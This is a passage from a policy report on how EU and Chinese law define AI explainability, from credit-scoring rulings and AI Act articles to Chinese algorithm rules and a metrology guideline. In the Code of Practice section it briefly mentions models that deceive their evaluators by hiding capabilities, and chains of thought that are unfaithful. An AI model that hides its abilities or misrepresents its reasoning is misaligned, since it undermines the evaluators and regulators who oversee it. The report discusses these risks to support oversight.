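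The later ruling dealt with how much the agency has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing ten euros a month. The operator cited only an automated credit check by the agency now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the German technology news site Heise reported. But the information the agency gave CK suggested that her credit was good. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and the case went on to an Austrian court. According to the CJEU's press release, that court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by withholding meaningful information about the logic of the credit check, or at least by failing to justify why it couldn't provide it. When CK tried to have the decision enforced, another court in Vienna asked the CJEU what the agency had to disclose.

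In *CK contre Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, usually called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that a person whose credit is scored can require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result (quoted in *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, on the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen). The explanation has to let her understand which of her data the agency used and how, so a leaflet on how credit scoring generally works would not be enough.

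The Court also ruled that the agency can't meet its duty by handing over everything. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a complex formula, an algorithm or a detailed account of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. CK needs the explanation to give her point of view and contest the decision, as Article 22 allows, and she can't do that with a formula she doesn't understand. A bank that sent an applicant every weight in its neural network would fall short of the requirement for the same reason. The agency also can't refuse to explain its system because it is too complicated.

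The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is very close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. For the loan applicant, the sentence about earning £45,000 would probably be enough, although the Court said only that the national court could accept an explanation of this kind.

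The word "actually" also brings the ruling close to requiring faithful explanations. An explanation built on a simpler imitation of the bank's network, such as one that used postcodes instead of income, would describe a procedure that the bank never applied. The applicant cannot discover this herself, but the data protection authority or a court might. The CJEU held that an agency must give them the disputed information if it believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see, so it may see far more of the system than she does. An Austrian rule under which requests were normally refused to protect trade secrets was incompatible with this weighing of interests, as datenschutz notizen also report.

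Article 86 of the AI Act separately gives the person a right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The bank might tell her that its network scored her application at 540, that a loan officer refuses most applications below 600, and that her income and two missed payments weighed most in the refusal. The bank must give her this explanation even if it bought the network from another company.

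Article 86 reaches some decisions that the GDPR does not. A deployer only has to have based its decision on the system's output, so the right also covers a loan officer who considers the score and then makes up her own mind. In other ways it is narrower:

- The system must be on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, and the right leaves out the systems on that list that concern critical infrastructure.
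- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.
- EU or national law can make exceptions.
- The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it elsewhere.

The last condition has become more important. Shortly before the EU adopted the Act, an opinion piece for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, pointed out that Article 86 adds less if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation. The Court of Justice has since confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that it does. Article 86 will therefore matter mostly where a person makes the final decision with a machine's help, as many lenders and employers would say they do. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge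 the decision effectively. Article 86 doesn't set that standard or specify how detailed the "main elements" have to be.

People also need to know that an AI system was involved before they can ask about it. Under Article 26 of the Act, deployers who use an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people.

### The organisation that uses the system

No article of the AI Act defines transparency. The Act's fullest definition is in Recital 27 and comes from ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. It says that transparency means developing and using AI systems in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability", making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, telling deployers what the system can and can't do, and informing affected people of their rights. Explainability is therefore one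 part of transparency in the Act, but the recital doesn't define it.

Article 13 of the AI Act contains the main duty towards deployers. Providers must design high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A loan officer, for example, has to understand what a credit score of 540 means, how far she can rely on it and when it's likely to be wrong. She could understand all this without knowing which internal features produced the score. Recital 72 goes further and says the design should enable deployers to understand how the system works, but a recital can only influence how courts read Article 13.

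Much of Article 13 concerns the instructions for use that come with the system. The provider must always state the intended purpose, the level of accuracy against which it tested the system, and the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. The items closest to explanation are required only "where applicable". These are the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and information that helps deployers interpret that output. A provider could take this to mean that a system with no explanation function has nothing to describe. A stricter reading is that a credit-scoring system without one isn't transparent enough in the first place. The Act doesn't settle the question, and European standards bodies are still writing most of the technical standards that might resolve it.

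Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider must build the system, and supply it to the deployer, in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limits, resist the tendency to trust a machine too readily, and override or stop it. They must also be able "to correctly interpret" its output, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available" (Springlex, *Article 14 Human oversight*). This is the closest the Act comes to naming explanation methods, though it mentions them only as an example and doesn't specify which ones. A saliency map, a list of the entries that most affected a score, or an analysis of internal features could all count. But "correctly" implies that an interpretation can be wrong, so a tool that gives the loan officer a plausible but false reason shouldn't satisfy the article.

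### The public

Article 50 is the AI Act's transparency rule for the general public, and it requires the least explanation. According to the European Commission's summary of the article, providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, and must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated or manipulated content. Deployers must tell people when they are being exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, disclose deepfakes, and label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

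In all these cases, the public learns that AI is involved but not why it produced a particular output. A bank's chatbot that identifies itself as an AI meets the disclosure requirement in Article 50 even if nobody can explain the advice it gives. Article 53 also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train each model.

### Regulators and downstream developers

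The provider of a high-risk system such as the loan scorer must write technical documentation before putting the system on the market. Annex IV of the Act requires this documentation to cover the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the system is meant to optimise. National authorities can inspect the documentation and the training data. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and tests and audits based on the documentation have proved insufficient. They could infer little from a neural network's source code about what the network had learned.

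The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, strengthened the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's department for enforcing the Act. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Office supervises most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems within very large online platforms. It may order the companies concerned to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", and may question staff during an inspection. The regulation does not specify whether an explanation must concern an output, a design choice or the model's internals.

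Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, and to give a shorter set of information to companies that build the model into their products. Openly released models are largely exempt unless they pose systemic risk. Annex XI lists what the documentation for authorities must cover, including the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, computing power, and the design of the training process. Annex XII lists what downstream companies must receive, such as how to integrate the model and what kinds of input it accepts. Under Article 53, this information should give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do.

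Annex XI requires the provider to document "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". The drafters probably meant the main settings and design variables, as in older kinds of model. If they meant the weights, no provider could do this for a large language model, but the words "as applicable" would allow providers to omit it.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which the European Commission describes in its questions and answers as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. For these models,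 Section 2 of Annex XI also requires a detailed description of the evaluations, their results and their limitations. A company could meet all these requirements by reporting what it did and what the model does, without explaining how the model does it.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either to check compliance when requests for information have proved insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model through an interface "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this request for access as the most significant part of the evaluation power.

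Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), such access may include the model's weights and the ability "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The regulation doesn't define "system state", but for a neural network it would naturally include the activations. An evaluator with this access could use probes, activation patching and steering. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also make the provider switch off logging, since the provider could otherwise use the logs to see what the evaluators were looking for.

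The Commission can choose whether to use these powers and how much access to request, and nothing obliges it to look inside a model. If it requests access, the provider has to comply or risk a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The regulation doesn't specify what the evaluators should do once they have access. Outsiders usually can't repeat a company's internal analysis because they lack access, and the regulation removes that obstacle for the Commission's evaluators.

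### The Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out how companies should evaluate a model, which Article 55 does not. Independent experts led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the chapter for the Commission. It applies only to models with systemic risk, and its drafters say they assumed this would mean about 5 to 15 companies (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Code is voluntary, and companies that don't sign it can show in other ways that they comply with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

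Several passages in the chapter relate to explainability, model internals or reasoning traces. In the table, "duty" means a commitment a company makes by signing.

| Place in the chapter | Content | Duty or option |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3, sources of systemic risk | A lack of appropriate explainability or transparency in the model | Duty to take it into account when identifying risks |
| Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams | Access to activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought | Duty to give adequate access; these kinds of access only "as appropriate" |
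| Appendix 3.5, outside evaluators before release | Evaluation by qualified independent experts with adequate access | Duty, with exceptions |
| Measure 3.5, monitoring after release | Free access for outside evaluators to the model and, where they exist, its chains of thought | Duty, with an exception for models similar to ones already shown to be safe |
| Measure 5.1, safety mitigations | Removing training data that could lead to unfaithful chains of thought | Option, given as an example |
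| Measure 5.1, safety mitigations | Techniques for making chain-of-thought reasoning transparent | Option, given as an example of an emerging method |

Appendix 3.4 comes closer to mechanistic interpretability than any other part of the EU's rules for companies. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each internal value, and logits are the scores a model gives to each possible next token before it picks one. A team with gradients, logits and activations could do much of the work described in the previous section. But under the chapter, the company judges what access is appropriate, taking into account the security risk of wider access to the model. A company that gave its evaluators only the model's answers would have to argue that they needed nothing more.

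That argument may not be hard to make, because the chapter's examples of evaluation methods don't require internal access. They include question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing, studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and experiments on models deliberately trained to have a flaw. Signatories do promise to use methods that are at least state of the art and to reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by hiding what it can do. If internal analysis became the best way to catch such deception, those promises would presumably cover it, but the auditing benchmarks in the previous section suggest that it isn't the best way yet.

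Outside evaluators should in principle get the same kinds of access before release as the company's own teams, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company looked for qualified evaluators and found none. This would be a big change from usual practice. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025), which argues for wider access, notes that most outside assessments only cover a model's inputs and outputs, and that evaluators need different levels of access to study different aspects of safety. Much like the Code, it also treats security and confidentiality as real obstacles.

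After release, the chapter is more specific about reasoning traces than about internals. Evaluators should get the model's chains of thought (the working that some models write out before they answer) and also those of the version with the fewest safety restrictions, but the corresponding passage doesn't mention activations. Chains of thought are easy to read and often informative, but they can be unfaithful, as in Lindsey and colleagues' cosine example. The drafters seem to have known about this problem, since they suggest that companies choose training data to try to prevent unfaithful chains of thought, among other tendencies.

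The chapter also requires a company to explain its own judgement. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report justifying its conclusion that the systemic risks are acceptable. The report must describe the evaluations and include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that the Office can interpret the results for itself. A regulator can use such a report to hold a company to account even if nobody understands the model's internals, but its reasoning will depend heavily on how trustworthy behavioural tests are.

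Following the Code doesn't legally prove compliance. The Digital Omnibus describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and says they don't create a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that a company has met its obligations. Only official European standards can create that presumption, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service keeps up to date. CSET thought the chapter might still shape expectations elsewhere, and called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

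### What applies now and what the EU postponed

As of December 2026, the loan applicant has to rely on the GDPR for an explanation. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force six days before that date, moved the start to 2 December 2027. For AI within regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The main reasons given in the Omnibus are that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities they needed.

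The delay affects Articles 13, 14 and 26, and the technical documentation for high-risk systems. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems in Annex III, and the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. A court would most likely find that the right covers no systems before then.

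The Act's high-risk rules won't apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. A bank that puts its network into service in November 2027 and keeps the design could therefore avoid owing its customers the explanations required by Article 86, though it would still owe them those required by the GDPR. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

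The rules for general-purpose models are further along. Articles 53 and 55 have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to demand access from providers of general-purpose models, and to fine them, since 2 August 2026, and the detailed rules on access followed on 10 August. Article 50 has also applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of generative systems that were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to start marking the systems' output.

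The table below applies the four questions from the first section to the main provisions. The laws rarely specify a test for whether an explanation is good enough, so the fifth column lists the checks that their procedures make possible.

| Provision | What the explanation covers | Who receives it | Purpose | How anyone can check it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 13 and 14 | The general logic of fully automated decisions and their consequences | The person whose data the organisation uses | To know about the decision-making in advance | A data protection authority compares the notice with the system | May 2018 |
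| GDPR Articles 15 and 22, as the CJEU reads them | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The person affected, on request | To understand and contest the decision | An authority or court examines the details, including trade secrets | May 2018 |
| AI Act Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected, on request | Not stated; presumably to understand and challenge the decision | She complains to an authority; the Act sets no test | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 in practice |
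| AI Act Article 13 | The system's purpose, accuracy, limits and outputs | The deployer | To interpret outputs and use them appropriately | The provider assesses most Annex III systems itself; authorities can inspect | December 2027 for Annex III |
| AI Act Article 14 | The system's capacities, limits and outputs | The people who oversee it | To notice errors and override or stop the system | As for Article 13 | December 2027 for Annex III |
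| AI Act Article 50 | The fact that AI is in use or made the content | The public | To avoid deception | Anyone can look for the notice, and software can look for the marks | August 2026 |
| AI Act Article 53 and Annexes XI and XII | How the provider built and tested the model, and what it can do | The AI Office, national authorities and downstream companies | To supervise the model or build on it | The AI Office requests documents and more information | August 2025 |
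| AI Act Article 55 | Evaluations, systemic risks and serious incidents | The AI Office | To reduce systemic risk | The AI Office reviews the results or evaluates the model itself | August 2025 |
| AI Act Article 92 | Whatever the evaluation needs, possibly including weights and internal states | The Commission and its experts | To check compliance or investigate systemic risk | The experts run their own tests | August 2026 |

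## What do Chinese laws and policy documents mean by explainability?

Chinese regulators mostly use the everyday verb 说明 (shuōmíng, "to explain" or "to give an account of") for enforceable duties. They use 可解释性 (explainability) for a quality that developers should improve, and this term appears much more in guidance than in binding rules. For example, in China, as in the EU, someone who is refused a loan by a bank's computer can ask the bank to explain. The Chinese article that gives them this right uses 说明, not 可解释性.

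Only some Chinese AI policy documents bind companies. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws. Ministries and regulators, above all the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issue rules with titles such as 规定 ("provisions") and 办法 ("measures"), which companies must also obey. Standards whose numbers begin with GB/T are voluntary, and a 指引 ("guideline") or 框架 ("framework") normally creates no legal duties of its own. But a regulator can use a voluntary standard to judge whether a company has met a binding rule.

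### What a person can ask for

Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is the nearest Chinese equivalent to Article 22 of the GDPR. Organisations that use personal data for automated decisions must ensure 决策的透明度 ("the transparency of the decision-making") and fair results. If such a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, they can require the organisation 予以说明 ("to give an explanation") and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The law's definition of automated decision-making mentions programs that assess a person's credit status, so it covers automated loan decisions.

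The Chinese right to an explanation may be broader than the European one in one respect. Article 24 uses the word 仅 ("solely") in the part about refusing a decision, but not in the part about explanations. A loan applicant could therefore argue that the bank owes her an explanation even if a loan officer looked at the score before turning her down. The EU needed a separate provision, Article 86 of the AI Act, to cover that case clearly.

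Article 24 doesn't specify what the explanation must contain. A bank might describe in general terms how it scores applicants, or tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income. Under the GDPR, the CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, but Article 24 has no comparable wording. Article 48 separately lets people ask an organisation to explain its rules for handling personal data. If that already covers the general description, Article 24 can reasonably be read as requiring something about the particular decision, though a bank could dispute this.

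If the bank ignores her, she can sue under Article 50. The bank must also assess the effects on individuals before making automated decisions and keep the assessment for at least three years. A regulator could compare that record with what the bank told her.

Article 24 also bans unreasonable differences in price. Chinese consumers had complained for years that platforms used data on their habits to charge loyal customers more, a practice known as 大数据杀熟 (roughly, "using big data to fleece regulars"). The article protects people mainly as consumers. An explanation that helps them notice and contest unfair treatment would serve that purpose even if no one understood the model's internals.

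### Recommendation algorithms

The CAC and three other agencies issued the Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions, which took effect in March 2022. They cover online services that use algorithms to recommend, rank, filter or generate content, or to dispatch work, as in food delivery. Three articles deal with explanation in different ways.

Article 16 requires companies to tell users that they use such algorithms, and to publish the 基本原理、目的意图和主要运行机制 ("basic principles, purposes and main operating mechanisms"). A video app could probably do this by stating that it ranks clips by its predictions of how likely a user is to watch, like or share them. Users would then know roughly how the service works, but not why it showed them a particular clip.

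Article 17 comes closer to individual explanation. If a company's use of algorithms has a major effect on a user's rights and interests, the company must 依法予以说明 ("explain in accordance with the law") and take responsibility. The article uses the same verb as the Personal Information Protection Law and again does not specify what the explanation must contain. It also lets users switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, and choose or delete labels the service has attached to them, such as "gambler", without needing to understand the model.

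可解释性 appears in Article 12 of the provisions, which only "encourages" (鼓励) companies to improve the 透明度和可解释性 ("transparency and explainability") of their rules for searching, ranking, selecting, pushing and displaying content. Its stated aim is to avoid bad effects on users and reduce disputes. So companies can't break Article 12 in the way they can break Article 16 or 17, which risks a warning and, in serious cases, a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

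In September 2021, nine Chinese agencies published guiding opinions on algorithms that urged companies to 做好算法结果解释 ("explain algorithmic results well"). The provisions, which came a few months later, still required companies to publish basic principles, but required them to explain results only in cases with a major effect on a user.

### What companies tell the state

The same provisions set up a filing system (算法备案). Within ten working days of launching a service, a company must send the CAC its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment report and the text it plans to publish. The CAC then has 30 working days to register a complete filing. It issues a number that the company must display, and publishes some of the information, including a short account of the algorithm's purpose and principles. The self-assessment report goes only to the state.

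The filing requirement applies to services with 舆论属性或者社会动员能力 ("public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation"). These are usually services that let people share information or that could influence many people at once. A bank's internal loan scorer would normally be exempt, although the bank's decisions may affect applicants far more than a video app's recommendations affect its users. This suggests that the CAC's main purpose was not to have decisions explained to the people they affect.

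The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, follow a similar pattern. Under Article 4, providers should take effective measures to raise the 透明度 ("transparency") of their services and make generated content more accurate and reliable, but the article doesn't mention 可解释性. Article 19 requires providers, during official inspections, to explain the sources, scale and types of their training data, their labelling rules and their 算法机制机理 ("algorithmic mechanisms and principles"). The verb is again 予以说明, but here providers give the explanation to the government. They must also give the inspectors any necessary technical and data support.

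In Article 19, 机理, a scientific word for the mechanism behind a phenomenon, probably refers to how engineers designed the algorithm. The article is almost certainly not a demand for mechanistic interpretability. The 2022 provisions already used 算法机制机理 for recommendation algorithms, in an article that requires companies to check their algorithmic mechanisms, models, data and results regularly. That article lists models separately, which suggests that the phrase doesn't refer to a model's internal workings. The rest of Article 19 fits this reading, because a company can describe its data sources and labelling rules from its own records, but no company could give a full account of the mechanisms that a large language model has learned.

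The first draft of the generative AI measures, from April 2023, treated the information as partly for users. Providers had to supply details that could affect users' 信任、选择 ("trust and choices"), but only when the authorities asked. The final version dropped the reference to users.

Public-facing generative AI services that could influence opinion must also go through a security assessment and filing. Companies use GB/T 45654-2025, a voluntary standard on basic security requirements that took effect in November 2025, to prepare. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates core socialist values. Providers that follow it test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and publish the service's limitations and summary information about the model and algorithms. These disclosures provide transparency, but the standard has no provision for explaining the reasons behind an answer.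 Explanation adds little for this purpose, because an inspector can check whether a chatbot produces banned content by questioning it.

Separate labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require visible or audible marks on much AI-generated content, along with hidden marks in the file's metadata. Like Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, they require disclosure that AI generated the content but not an explanation of how it did so.

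### Ethics committees

Ethics review committees became more important readers in spring 2026, when the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other departments issued the 人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行） ("Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)"). The law firm Merits & Tree lists the measures among the new rules of April and May in its *人工智能月刊* (2026). In an ethics review, a committee at a university, institute or company considers explainability when it examines a project before the work goes ahead.

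The draft that MIIT published for comment in August 2025 listed 透明可解释 ("transparent and explainable") among the points for review committees to consider. They would ask whether developers had reasonably disclosed a system's purpose, operating logic and risks, and whether they had used effective technical means to improve its explainability (可解释性). The second question goes further than anything in the 2022 provisions, because a committee could ask a developer what it had tried. But the draft does not define "effective", so a team could offer a ranking of the inputs that mattered or an analysis of internal features. MIIT has since launched a pilot programme for AI ethics review, according to SESEC (2026), a European office in China that follows Chinese standardisation.

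An August 2026 guideline on medical imaging suggests how reviewers might handle the problem in one field. A subcommittee of China's national science and technology ethics committee wrote it, and the Ministry of Science and Technology published it. Liu (2026), in *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步*, reports that it makes 强化透明可信 ("strengthening transparency and trustworthiness") an ethical principle. Qu Jingjing, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, told Liu that this should help make a system's technical logic, and how it reaches its reading of a scan, 可阐释、可核验 ("explicable and verifiable").

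However, the measures Liu describes for the "algorithmic black box" (算法黑箱) are mostly tests. Algorithms should reach suitable levels of sensitivity (the share of ill patients they catch) and specificity (the share of healthy patients they clear). Developers should repeat their tests, check the results on different scanners, in different hospitals and with different groups of patients, and look for bias at each stage from data collection to evaluation. These tests make the algorithm safer to use, but a hospital could do them all and still not know why the algorithm marked a shadow on one patient's lung.

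### The safety frameworks

Guidance uses 可解释性 much more freely. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 lists 可解释性差 ("poor explainability") among the risks that come from models and algorithms themselves rather than from how people use them. To address it, the framework calls for continued improvement in 可解释性、可预测性 ("explainability and predictability") and clear explanations of a system's internals and outputs.

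According to the end of that sentence, which has received less attention, explanations should accurately reflect "the process by which AI systems produce outcomes" (正确反映人工智能系统产生结果的过程). This is close to a definition of faithfulness. None of the binding Chinese rules on algorithms and generative AI sets such a demanding standard. However, the framework doesn't describe how to check whether an explanation is accurate.

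The framework also calls for research on explainability, covering the transparency and trustworthiness of AI decisions and ways of correcting errors. It links this research to preventing harm from unintended decisions. A safety researcher could accept that as a reason to study a model's internals.

Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. China's national internet emergency centre, CNCERT, led the drafting under the CAC's guidance, with research institutes and companies. The new version kept the demand for constant improvement in explainability and predictability, including a system's internal structure and reasoning logic. The larger changes were elsewhere:

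- It added a principle of 可信应用、防范失控 ("trustworthy application and preventing loss of control").
- It sorted risks into three groups instead of two, with a new group for the wider effects of AI use on society and the environment.
- It proposed grading risks by how and where people use a system, how capable the system is and how widely it is in use.

Loss of control therefore became more prominent between the two versions, while the wording on explainability hardly changed. Neither version is law, so a developer that ignored the passage on internal structure would not break any rule unless a regulator or a binding standard later adopted it.

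Other recent guidance is less demanding. In October 2025 the CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning commission, issued guidelines on large models in government work. These keep the models in an 辅助型 ("assisting") role and address false or invented answers mainly through human checks and limits on use. On 19 May 2026 TC260 published 人工智能应用伦理安全指引 1.0 ("Ethics-Safety Guidelines for AI Applications 1.0"), whose subjects include automated decisions and algorithm governance. SESEC describes the document as a principle-based reference for companies, regulators and testing bodies, and says TC260 will update it regularly.

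### Measuring the inside of AI systems

Nine days later, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the NDRC announced the 人工智能计量体系和能力建设指引（2026版） ("Guideline for the AI Metrology System and Capacity Building, 2026 edition"), which deals with model internals more directly. Metrology, the science of measurement, provides shared units, reference instruments and reference materials, so that a kilogram is the same from one factory to another. AI has few of these. Two laboratories can report different accuracy for the same model because they used different questions, and a buyer has no agreed way to tell which figure to trust.

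According to Xinhua's Chinese report, *两部门布局人工智能计量能力建设* (2026), the guideline covers six areas, from basic measurement references to the use of AI in metrology, and 14 sectors, including manufacturing, healthcare and transport. One sentence in the report concerns explainability. To address 算法"黑箱" ("the algorithmic black box") and 决策可解释性差 ("the poor explainability of decisions"), the guideline calls for work on key technologies such as 内部状态监测与表征 ("monitoring and characterising the internal states") of AI systems. The aim is to make AI performance 可测量、可比较、可追溯 ("measurable, comparable and traceable").

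The guideline almost certainly doesn't oblige companies to monitor the internal states of their models. The object of the sentence is 攻关 (gōngguān, literally "to storm a mountain pass"), the usual official term for concentrated research on a hard technical problem. The guideline therefore sets a problem for researchers rather than a requirement for products. The next steps that Xinhua lists are for SAMR, which will set up research centres and run pilots in fields such as healthcare and "smart" regulation. Xinhua mentions no duty for developers, no deadline and no penalty.

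The document's form supports this reading. It is a guideline, which has less legal force than a ministry's formal rules. Under China's Legislation Law, even those rules can't add to companies' obligations without a basis in a law or in a regulation, decision or order of the State Council, the central government.

English accounts can easily leave readers thinking the guideline is more binding than it is. *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities* (Tang, 2026), an article in Science and Technology Daily, correctly says that the guideline "calls for research" on internal states, but later says that it "mandates" the development of reference datasets. Xinhua's Chinese verb there is weaker, 明确提出 ("explicitly proposes"). Xinhua's *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building* (2026) uses a better English word, "roadmap", because a roadmap sets out where a government wants to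 go.

Chinese commentary can mislead in the same way. Wei and Zeng (2026), in the China Economic Times, refer to the guideline's 方向性要求, literally "directional requirements". They say officials still have to turn these into task lists, projects and services before anything happens, so the "requirements" are closer to objectives.

This conclusion rests on press accounts that probably all follow one announcement. Wang (2026), in the Economic Information Daily, uses nearly the same words about internal states as Xinhua and attributes the news to SAMR. The guideline's full text may describe the research in more detail. But a binding duty on AI companies would have been the most newsworthy thing in it, and neither the press reports of SAMR's announcement nor the commentaries mention one.

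The sentence's importance also depends on what "internal states" means. The guideline refers to AI systems (AI系统) rather than models, and the internal state of a factory robot could include its temperature or memory use. But the reports connect the research to black boxes and unexplained decisions, so the phrase more naturally refers to a neural network's activations. The word 表征 (biǎozhēng) also supports this reading, because it is the Chinese term for a network's internal "representations", the patterns that mechanistic interpretability studies. In metrology, however, it means characterising something, as a chemist characterises a material, so a specialist in either field could read the phrase as describing their own work.

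The Economic Daily's commentary *给人工智能装上"仪表盘"* (2026) compares the plan to fitting AI with a 仪表盘 ("dashboard"). The comparison suits monitoring better than explanation. A driver who sees the temperature needle enter the red knows she should stop, even if she doesn't know what is wrong with the engine. Similarly, a linear probe can detect a problem in a model without explaining its cause. This kind of monitoring is the part of interpretability research with the best results so far.

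However, a measuring instrument has to be checked against something known. A laboratory can test a thermometer in melting ice because the temperature of melting ice is well established, but nobody has a list of the true features in a commercial language model. Korznikov and colleagues got around this by using artificial data. Metrologists could naturally contribute reference data or models with known internals, which would be useful to researchers in any country. The guideline includes plans for reference datasets, but the press reports describe them as material for training and testing algorithms.

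Internal states are also a small part of the programme. Wei and Zeng discuss all six areas, including measures of reasoning ability, output quality, data quality and computing efficiency, without mentioning internal states. They worry mainly that sellers use parameter counts, leaderboard scores and demonstrations to suggest abilities that a product lacks in real use. Behavioural tests can deal with most such exaggeration. In November 2026 SAMR and MIIT announced ten priority metrology projects in ten fields, including AI. CCTV News's report on the projects, *两部门联合发布十大计量重点攻关项目* (2026), doesn't mention internal states either.

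The guideline is nonetheless the strongest evidence that Chinese policy extends to the internal workings of models. The State Council's 2017 AI development plan had set researchers the goal of AI with 高可解释性 ("high explainability"), but they could pursue that by building simpler models or attaching better explanations to outputs, whereas monitoring internal states requires looking inside the system. Wei and Zeng also expect metrology to support 合规审查 ("compliance review") and the tracing of responsibility, so a reliable measure of internal states might eventually gain legal force through a standard that regulators use.

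The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model's weights and internal states, but it has no stated programme for what evaluators should measure there. China has made measurement a research goal, but its inspection rules refer only to "necessary" technical and data support. That phrase might cover model weights, though it doesn't name them.

### What the explanations are for

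Most of the binding duties serve consumer protection or state supervision. Users receive a summary and, in serious cases, an explanation of a decision that affected them, though the required depth is unspecified. The authorities receive much more information about a company and its algorithm, including the self-assessment report, and can ask about training data, labelling and design.

Content security determines which companies have to tell the authorities the most. Filing depends on a service's potential influence on public opinion, and both the 2022 provisions and the 2023 measures require companies to promote officially approved values. The transparency rules also have purposes beyond censorship, since the 2022 provisions protect delivery workers from unreasonable schedules and shoppers from unfair prices. Supervising content doesn't create much demand for explainability, because the CAC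 can judge a chatbot by what it writes.

The main purpose of the medical imaging and metrology guidelines is reliability. Both treat opacity as a problem because users can't tell when a system will fail, and most of the remedies they propose are better tests. Interpretability could help find problems that tests miss, such as an algorithm that reads the label of a particular scanner instead of the patient's lung, but neither guideline depends on it.

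Preventing loss of control is the purpose of explainability closest to the aims of AI safety researchers, and it appears mainly in documents without legal force. China's national ethical norms for AI, which a government expert committee published in 2021, list explainability (可解释性) alongside controllability (可控性). The TC260 frameworks make the connection more explicit by presenting explainability as a way to avoid unintended decisions. Chinese officials have therefore recognised the safety argument for understanding models, but haven't based a legal duty on it.

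### The missing AI law

A national AI law could change this, but China doesn't have one. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a draft AI law for the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The 2025 plan omitted it and referred more loosely to legislation for the "healthy development" (健康发展) of AI. The legislature instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026. The article supports research on algorithms and other key technologies and calls for better ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it doesn't give anyone a right to an explanation.

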